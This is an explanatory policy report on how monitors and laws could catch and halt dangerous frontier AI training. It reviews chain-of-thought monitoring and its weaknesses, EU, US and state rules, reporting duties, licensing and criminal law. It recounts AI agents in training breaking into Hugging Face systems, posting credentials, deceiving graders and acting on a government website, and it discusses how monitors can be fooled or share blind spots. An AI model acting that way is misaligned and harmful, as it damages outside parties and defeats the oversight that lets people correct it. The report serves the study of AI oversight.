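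### OpenAI's automated alarm

AI developers have the most advanced tools. Many of these tools rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or another AI read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and it can be frank. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." A tool that monitored only network traffic might have recorded an ordinary connection to a popular website.

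OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company introduced in August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

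According to OpenAI, people have to order this pause, although Fortune (2026) calls it automatic. The company describes fully autonomous shutdown as an eventual goal. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if the on-call staff didn't answer.

Running lightweight detectors first saves computation, but the investigators examine only what the detectors pass on. If the detectors passed on 90% of serious misconduct and the investigators recognised 90% of that, the system would catch 81%. Even with this saving, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers. If half the chips at the 100,000-chip site were producing answers for reinforcement learning, monitoring them would take the equivalent of 10,000 more chips, worth about $300 million. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the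 company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, because the agents regained internet access about three days before Hugging Face's servers first leaked confidential data to them. But this is a company's claim about its own product, made after the event, and the monitors in its review had the benefit of hindsight.

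Before the attack, OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its large reinforcement learning runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that went wrong. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An authority that asked only whether a developer had a monitor, without asking what it covered, would have been falsely reassured.

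Even when the alarm works as planned, a pause can come up to an hour after suspicious activity is detected. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents can do a lot in less than an hour.

| Date in 2026 | Starting point | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform | They used it to run a web search | 5 minutes |
| 11 July | Agents uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face | They posted the company's own credentials on the message board | 29 minutes |
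| 11 July | Agents prepared a second kind of attack | They ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers | 36 minutes |

An alarm at the start of any of these steps could have come too late to prevent that step. But the July attack took days to develop, so a pause on 8 July would probably have stopped it. The 30-minute limits are much better suited to misconduct that builds up gradually than to a model that needs only one successful step, such as copying its weights to an outside computer.

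### Anthropic's equivalent

Fortune reports that Anthropic has built a tool similar to OpenAI's. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the changes Anthropic made after its own incidents also included real-time monitoring.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an earlier version, in which AI looked for sabotage by other AI. The system could flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. Axios adds that Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

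In those tests, the monitoring caught only some of the simulated attacks, and few of them reliably. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. These results look less impressive than OpenAI's claim but are more informative, because somebody was trying to defeat the monitor. The results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the current system may perform differently.

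### A weaker watcher and shared blind spots

An authority may have to use an older AI model to judge a newer one. Goertzel's proposed AI nanny avoids this problem because it would be smarter than everyone it supervised, as a person is smarter than a chimp. Police investigating a secret frontier project could have AI tools that are less capable than the system being built.

A monitor can be useful even if it is weaker than the system it watches, because it can recognise a plan that it could not have devised. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the graders. Anthropic found that monitoring language models' reasoning and outputs together prevented them from thinking about malicious tasks undetected. But that result applies to the models of the time, and provides little evidence about a system much more capable than its monitor.

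OpenAI plans for its protection to improve along with its models, and expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a developer uses its newest model as the monitor, the monitor is no longer weaker than the model it watches, but the two may share the same blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of serious misconduct and their mistakes are independent, only 1% gets past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% still does.

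A monitor might also be persuaded by the text it reads. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because it recognised that running code there was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. The first agent wasn't a monitor, and others on the board refused to take part, so this is only weak evidence that a monitor could be persuaded. Using monitors from several developers should help, although models trained on much the same internet text may still share weaknesses.

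Few governments have their own frontier models, so most would have to rent a capable monitoring model from one of the companies they monitor.

### Data that the developer supplies

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the operator records the model's reasoning and lets somebody read it. People running a secret project have no reason to do either. To catch them, an authority would have to rely on outside evidence or on physical readings from the chips. Statistical classifiers can already analyse these readings to some extent.

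At a declared site, the authority has to check that the logs are genuine and complete. Rerunning a sample of the declared work would expose false entries, but the authority would also need to account for the rest of the chips' time, in case the developer had left some work out of the logs.

Gaps can also arise without dishonesty. A blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. An authority that received only the alerts could not have distinguished this gap from good behaviour. As with the power monitors, inspectors could occasionally test the alarm with harmless imitation violations. OpenAI is adding automated tests of its own security controls for a similar reason.

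### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Research cited by Fortune (2026), including work at Anthropic, found that a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved, and its other tests support that, but a model whose reasoning reveals less could also receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

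Future models could be designed in ways that make their reasoning harder to monitor. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without one, a monitoring method that authorities adopt now might stop working within a few generations of models.

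### Evidence that a court can examine

A court would probably want more than an AI monitor's opinion that a project was dangerous. Defence lawyers could ask how often the monitor was wrong, whether it would give the same answer twice, and whether their own expert could test it. Those questions are hard to answer if the monitor belongs to a private company that has since updated it.

An investigator can avoid much of this difficulty by using AI to find evidence and presenting the evidence itself. If a model finds a suspicious invoice among a million documents, the judge can read the invoice. For log entries, investigators would also have to preserve the originals and show that nobody had altered them. This approach is harder to use with the verdict-only inspector, which deliberately withholds the material behind its conclusion. The two sides could agree in advance that a verdict of "not compliant"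 would allow a judge to see the relevant material, but the developer would lose some of the secrecy that had made the inspection acceptable.

### Suspicion as a reason to inspect

Many of these objections matter less if AI only has to flag suspicious activity. A monitor that is weaker than the model it checks and often makes mistakes can still be useful if it helps human inspectors decide where to look. This is probably the best case for using existing tools, because they already do this fairly well.

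AI monitoring depends on people having enough time to investigate the alarms. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 set off a false alarm of the most serious kind, staff would get ten a day. At a rate of one in 1,000, they would get 1,000 a day, and spending half an hour on each would take more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff would be under pressure to dismiss alarms quickly. OpenAI's announcement of its monitoring system did not include a false-alarm rate.

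People also have to act on a correct alarm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff confirmed that an alarm was correct but let the evaluation continue. To address this, OpenAI now requires staff to justify continuing after a serious alert, instead of justifying a decision to stop.

Inspectors who respond only to alarms will miss whatever the monitor misses, so some inspections would have to be random. When OpenAI's system detects something serious, it pages the company's own safety, security and research teams, so a regulator would learn of it only if the company reported it.

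## What may regulators demand or forbid before a model is released?

The law determines whether a developer must tell anyone outside the company when its own monitors detect something serious. As of December 2026, the European Union had the strongest rules, with a statute that let officials demand documents, test a model and keep it off the market. The US federal government relied on voluntary promises, although some states had passed binding laws. None of these regimes gave an authority a clear power to halt a training run.

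| Regime | What triggers it | At what stage | What the authority sees | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | From the planning of the run, if the developer means to market the model | A notice and documents, and on request the model, its code and its weights | No express power |
| US reporting rule (2023 to January 2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Before and during training | Training plans, security measures and test results | No |
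| US order of June 2026 | A classified test of cyber ability | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | The model, if the developer agrees | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | A company's signature | Any stage the company's own controls cover | Whatever the company chooses to share | No |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Release and internal use | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports | No |
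| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Mainly release | Safety plans and incident reports | No |
| United Kingdom | A voluntary agreement | Usually before release | The model, on agreed terms | No |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Before launch | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | Not under these rules |

### The EU's threshold and the two-week notice

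The AI Act puts its main duties for frontier models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and markets it in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model below this threshold in the category. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

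A developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work from pre-training to later stages. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, computation used for fine-tuning or generating training data also counts toward the threshold. The recital also calls for officials to adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters because it can start the two weeks before training reaches the threshold. The 100,000-chip site from the earlier example passes 10^25 FLOP on its third day. If the two weeks began only then, the notice could arrive on day 17, when the site had done about 58% of a 10^26 FLOP run and 12 days remained.

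Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112*. A company that has planned a 10^26 FLOP run already knows, so its two-week notification period starts when it settles the plan, perhaps months before training begins. The Commission would still have to prove when the company knew, and a developer that wanted to delay could keep its plans vague.

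If nobody notifies the Commission, it can classify the model itself once it finds out. That does nothing to help it find out.

The EU rules also leave a gap for people who build on somebody else's model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, a third of its computation would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A group that obtained a model of that size could train it with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming the provider of a new model, although anyone who used that much to train a model from scratch would be well over the EU threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict further training at 10^23 FLOP, about 220 times lower than a third of GPT-5's estimated computation.

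### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It exercises this power through its AI Office, which prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If these don't resolve its concerns, it can formally request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can then evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an evaluation.

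Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access by invitation, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses its request.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. That rule would count against Accenture, which ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic chose it as an evaluator.

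The Commission may require a developer to turn off any logging of what evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning which tests to prepare for, but it also makes it harder for the developer to notice if an evaluator copies the model's weights.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures that the Commission can request from a developer after an evaluation: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a serious systemic risk, and limits on the model's availability, including withdrawal or recall. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or a fifth of the cost of the chips in the example. The fine would be less of a deterrent to a company that expects its next model to be worth far more.

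The normal procedure is also slow. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, while the example run lasts only 29 days. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue an interim order before it opens proceedings, but only if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

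### Do the EU's powers reach an unreleased model?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another provision exempts research, testing and development before that point. If a court read these exclusions literally, nearly every training run would fall outside the Act, because training is development. But then the duty to give notice before a model reaches the threshold would make little sense.

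The European Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines say that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* also tells developers to notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act in October 2026 by saying that its rules cover the whole lifecycle.

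This reading makes sense of both sets of provisions if the developer intends to market the model in the EU. The exclusions protect experiments that never become products, while the developer of a future product has duties from the first day of training. But the guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

It is much less clear whether the duties apply if the developer plans to keep the model for itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments in detail and concludes that the question remains open. Under recital 97, one of the provisions he considers, the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A company could argue that its research model qualifies, but the Commission could reply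 that a model that writes the code for the next commercial product is essential to that product.

The internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack is a test case because OpenAI never intended to release it. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. That suggests OpenAI did not want to rely on an exemption for research. But other models also took part in the attack, so the notification doesn't establish that the Act covered the internal one.

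Even if the Act applies, the Commission's power to stop training is uncertain. The strongest measures in Article 93 restrict access to a model, and withdrawing a model from the market does not stop anyone from training it. The Commission might have more success with its power to request steps that reduce a risk, such as pausing reinforcement learning until the developer's monitors work. Its power to issue interim orders is also open-ended, because the regulation mentions keeping a model off the market only as one possibility. If the Commission used either power to halt training, the developer would probably challenge it in court. The developer could also decide not to sell the model in the EU, which would weaken the Commission's claim to authority over it.

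The Commission can therefore probably learn about a declared training run and examine the unfinished model, provided the developer wants European customers, but it may not be able to stop the run.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI companies in dealings with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

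The Commission sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. A smaller group, which included developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how these developers would prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release.

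The questions about theft are the most relevant to early intervention, but answers to general questions about a company's precautions might not reveal what it was training at the time.

The requests also show how long the process takes. On 11 October, 48 days after Mätzler's date, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and whether they had affected the EU. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The entire 29-day run could have fit between the first requests and the October report.

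Part of the delay is procedural. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission has to send a second one before it can fine the company for not answering. Staffing is another limit. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office can now also call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

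The new powers have nonetheless changed the Commission's bargaining position. Before August, it wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model but could not require it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that, once the powers took effect, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

### The American reporting rule that ended in 2025

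The United States once had a rule aimed at training. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to describe how they protected the training and the weights, and share the results of safety tests. The order used an old defence-production law, so Congress did not have to pass a new one.

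The order also covered owners of large computing clusters, whether or not they were training anything. The main threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000-chip site in the example, with a peak of 9.9 × 10^19, would have fallen just below it, but about 1,000 more chips would have put it above.

Under the rule, officials could have learned of a frontier training run before it began, but they could not have forbidden it. The threshold was also too high to cover some important models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about two-thirds of the computation that would have triggered a report, but far more than the EU's threshold.

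President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since then, no federal rule has required an American developer to announce a training run in advance because of its size.

### Voluntary access and the White House accord

Trump's administration later became more interested in seeing models early. An order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, according to R&D World (2026). Whether the request covers a model depends on its cyber ability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark. The order describes this as a voluntary framework.

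The review comes when training is largely over, it doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps to itself, and a developer can decline to take part. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published shortly before the order, Hatheway (2026) argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She noted that the government's main AI testing body already worked through voluntary agreements with the big developers.

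Her criticism is fair if oversight means the power to prevent a release. But an early review could still let officials warn hospitals or power companies about flaws that a model had found, which makes it more a way to prepare for a dangerous model than to stop one.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies agreed an accord on safety controls. It has no legal force, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that Trump called its principles "morally binding". On 3 December, the companies accepted a timetable. Reuters lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives these dates:

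| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

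The second item is the most relevant to early intervention, because OpenAI's agents entered systems in unexpected ways while still in training. If the companies apply these controls during training as well as to finished models, they might catch similar conduct sooner. But each company will choose its own auditor, and this timetable doesn't require it to report the auditor's findings to the government.

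### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is misleading. The force has 120 days to report to the president, which means by around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

The force can recommend rules but has no reported power over developers. According to the Hindustan Times, the force's charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The force's report must also cover civil liberties and the possible effects of excessive regulation.

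Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies are responsible if their products hack websites. Democrats in Congress object that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her concern has a precedent in Biden's reporting rule, which disappeared in a day because it rested on a presidential order. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which may improve the chances of a statute, although Trump could still veto one.

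### State laws

With no federal statute, states including California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state regulation of AI, and Hatheway mentions a December 2025 order aimed at combating it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

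The law also applies to some models before release. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments. This is clearer than anything in the EU Act about models that stay inside the company. But California receives the developer's summary, while the Commission can demand the model itself. California's fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, or about 0.03% of the cost of the chips in the example.

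New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Legislators had earlier approved a version that would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which mainly requires disclosure.

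### The UK and China

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers, often before release, and the quality of its technical work has earned it good access. But a developer may refuse or limit that access. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that make the most powerful models, but has not yet done so.

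Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not apply to a purely internal model. This exemption may matter less than it would elsewhere, because Chinese officials can pressure a company without relying on a published rule.

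### What late reports cost

An incident in 2026 shows how late a report can arrive when developers have no clear duty to report promptly. In June, an AI-related breach affected an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received a report of it only in September, at least two months later. In that time, a developer could complete two runs like the one in the example.

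Stricter laws elsewhere might not have helped. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But those reports go to the AI Office, and reports under the state laws go to officials in California or New York. A developer could meet all these deadlines without telling the country whose system its agents had entered.

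In the other case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk, which cites *The New York Times*. Clayton said that the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. He cited the incident to explain why his force was considering mandatory reports.

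The twenty unfinished forms presumably did little damage, but they matter because agents that were supposed to be taking a test repeatedly acted on a live government website over several months. An earlier report might have led officials to ask what else the agents could reach.

A reporting duty can easily fail to cover this kind of warning. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Twenty incomplete visa applications would almost certainly not qualify, and a breach that exposed health records might not either.

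Basing the duty on what the model did would be better for early intervention. The duty could require a developer to report whenever a model entered an outside system without permission, even if nobody was hurt. The duty the Super Intelligence Force is examining seems to be of this kind, since it concerns hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. It might have alerted officials to OpenAI's agents in May, when they first exploited a flaw to reach the internet.

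The drawback is that if minor violations are common in ordinary training, officials could receive thousands of reports and overlook the serious ones. They could reduce the burden by asking for immediate notice only when a model reaches somebody else's system, and for a monthly summary of the rest.

### Protection for employees who report

A reporting duty works only if the company recognises an incident and decides to report it. Employees are the main check on whether it does both, so the law has to protect those who speak up.

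SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who builds the data centre, or a contractor who sees something alarming in the logs, has to rely on more general whistleblower law, which usually protects reports of lawbreaking and so is little help if the dangerous conduct is legal.

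The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. The AI Office now has an online tool for such reports, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says submissions are confidential. This could help the Commission discover a model that nobody had notified it about. An employee in California might still hesitate, since a European promise of confidentiality would not stop an American employer from suing for breach of contract.

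### Should developers need permission to train?

All of these regimes let a developer start training unless somebody finds a reason to object. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to show that its precautions were adequate before it could begin a large run. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a version of this to the US Senate, in which a new agency would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke their licences.

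The main advantage of a licence is that it gives the authority time. If a training run can't lawfully begin without approval, the authority can take longer than 29 days to decide and lose nothing. Unlicensed training is also fairly easy to prove, because the authority only has to show the size of the run.

Binding inspections would let regulators check that developers comply with the licence instead of relying on their promises. In an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups call on the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Hatheway compares AI with medicines, which companies must test under a framework set by the regulator. The comparison is imperfect, but it shows that private companies can work under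 strong public oversight.

Opponents of licensing argue that it would slow useful work. R&D World cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in 2026. A mandatory 30-day review would take up about 60% of that 49-day gap. Models that help doctors or repair software flaws would reach people later, and a developer might have thousands of expensive chips sitting idle while it waited for a decision.

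The severity of the delay would depend on staffing. Suppose each review took five people 30 days. If all 40 safety staff at the AI Office did nothing else, they could handle eight reviews at once, or about 97 a year. Six developers that each released a model every 49 days would need about 45 reviews a year. The office could manage that, but it also has to enforce the rest of the Act. A developer may also carry out many training runs for each model it releases, so a threshold set too low would quickly create a queue.

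Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can pay for lawyers, security staff and evaluators that a new company may not be able to afford. Critics of Altman's proposal suspected this was part of its appeal. The large companies would probably influence the standards as well. In *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Borak (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want the industry to lead the development of safety standards alongside government oversight. Large companies have most of the relevant expertise, so their involvement is hard to avoid, but it would let them write rules that their own practices already satisfy.

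A high threshold would reduce this problem. A company that can spend $3 billion on chips can afford to deal with a regulator, and small developers would not need a licence. But each time officials lowered the threshold, smaller companies would need licences too.

The most troubling objection is that the government could misuse these powers. Officials who decide which companies may train frontier models could reward political allies or demand favours from everyone else. An intelligence agency that inspected a model with strong cyber abilities might keep the software flaws it found for its own use. These dangers are greater if the decisions are secret and the company can't appeal. A law could require published criteria, written reasons and quick court review, although some evidence would have to remain confidential.

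Nobody can reliably test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an authority would have to license a training run based on the developer's precautions rather than the safety of the resulting model. Inspectors could check whether monitors cover every reinforcement learning run, who can copy the weights, and what staff must do when agents reach the internet without permission. In May 2026, OpenAI would have had trouble explaining what its staff must do in that situation. A licence based on these precautions would not guarantee a safe model.

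For now, the case for compulsory notice and inspection is stronger than the case for full licensing. Notice and inspection would restore the early warning that the United States gave up in 2025, and would delay a careful developer very little. Officials would also gain experience of real training runs before having to decide which ones to forbid. But an inspector who found something alarming during a run would still need the power to pause it, at least for long enough to investigate. A narrow emergency power to do so, subject to rapid review by a judge, would fill the most obvious gap in current laws without making every developer wait for permission.

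## Can police and courts act before any harm is done?

If no AI law lets an authority pause a training run, the authority can still turn to the general law that police, prosecutors and courts apply. But police normally need to suspect an offence before they can act. In the United States, they usually need a warrant to search a building, and a judge must find probable cause to believe that the building contains evidence of a crime. In England and Wales, the ordinary search warrant requires reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has already committed a serious offence.

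Training a large model is generally lawful, even if the people doing it think the result may be dangerous. A detective who knew everything about the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example might have no crime to name in a warrant application. The easiest basis for a warrant could be a lesser offence, such as smuggling the chips or lying to customs.

### Attempt, conspiracy and recklessness

Criminal law covers some conduct before anyone is hurt. In England, a person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit a crime and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Most American courts ask whether the person took a substantial step towards the crime. Conspiracy applies even earlier, because the crime is the agreement. US federal law, however, often also requires at least one conspirator to act on the plan.

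Both offences require an intention to commit a crime. Someone who trains a model to sabotage a power grid has that intention, but a company that hopes to cure diseases doesn't, however dangerous its model turns out to be. This lack of intent also makes it hard to prosecute after harm is done. Tsao, Luskin and Lammers (2024), in *How Will Criminal Law Enforcement Be Able to Police the Improper Use*, expect particular difficulty where a violation results from an AI's decisions rather than intentional human actions. The attack on Hugging Face seems to be such a case, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it.

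A person can commit reckless endangerment without intending or causing harm. In New York, the offender must create a substantial and unjustifiable risk of serious physical injury to another person, consciously disregard that risk, and fall far below a reasonable person's standard of conduct. Firing a gun into the air in a crowded street would qualify even if the bullet hit nobody. England has had a similar offence since 2022, when Parliament rewrote the law of public nuisance to cover anyone who intentionally or recklessly creates a risk of serious harm to the public. The maximum sentence is ten years.

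A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular training run created such a risk. This would be harder than proving that bullets are dangerous, because nobody has experience of superintelligence. The defence could also argue that possible medical benefits justified the risk.

A developer's own safety research might be the best evidence of recklessness, because it would show that staff knew about the danger. A developer that never looked for danger would leave less evidence. Prosecutions could therefore discourage the testing that early intervention depends on, unless courts also punished deliberate ignorance.

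Prosecutors have an easier case when they can point to harm that has already happened, but lawyers would still argue about whether a new model, with different training and safeguards, posed the same danger. Florida has opened a criminal investigation of ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI denies any connection. The investigation began only after people had died, and it concerns a product already on the market.

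### Offences of preparation and possession

Legislators can allow police to step in earlier by making preparation a crime. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to do anything to prepare for an act of terrorism with the intention of committing it or helping someone else to. The conduct can be as ordinary as renting a garage, and prosecutors don't have to identify a target. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence could already apply to a terrorist who rented chips to train a model for an attack, but not to a developer who meant no harm.

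Weapons law depends less on intention. In the United States, possessing a biological agent is a crime if research, protection or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify its type or quantity. The penalty is up to ten years in prison, even if the owner never planned to use the agent. Unauthorised possession of the smallpox virus carries at least 25 years in prison. The federal government can also ask a civil court for an injunction against someone who is only preparing to make a biological weapon.

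American nuclear law similarly forbids private citizens to make or possess a nuclear weapon, and requires them to have a licence to hold plutonium or enriched uranium. A prosecutor can prove that someone had unlicensed plutonium without showing that their bomb would have worked.

### Is a half-trained model like a pathogen?

These offences work well because experts can recognise the forbidden object. A laboratory can identify smallpox from its genetic sequence, and the sample is dangerous whatever its owner intends. But nobody can reliably tell from a half-trained model's weights what the finished model will be able to do. A peaceful-purpose test wouldn't help much either, because nearly every frontier developer can cite a peaceful purpose.

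The analogy with smallpox works better for models that somebody has already tested. A law could likewise forbid unauthorised possession of the weights of a particular model with dangerous cyber abilities. Police could recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but if someone had trained the copy a little further, they would need experts to show that it came from the original.

Smallpox is known to be dangerous, but a scientist who modifies a virus may not know in advance what the new version can do, so regulators also control which experiments a laboratory may carry out and what precautions it must take. The equivalent for AI would be to make it a crime to knowingly train a system above a compute threshold without permission. Police could then seek a warrant based on the training site's size and records.

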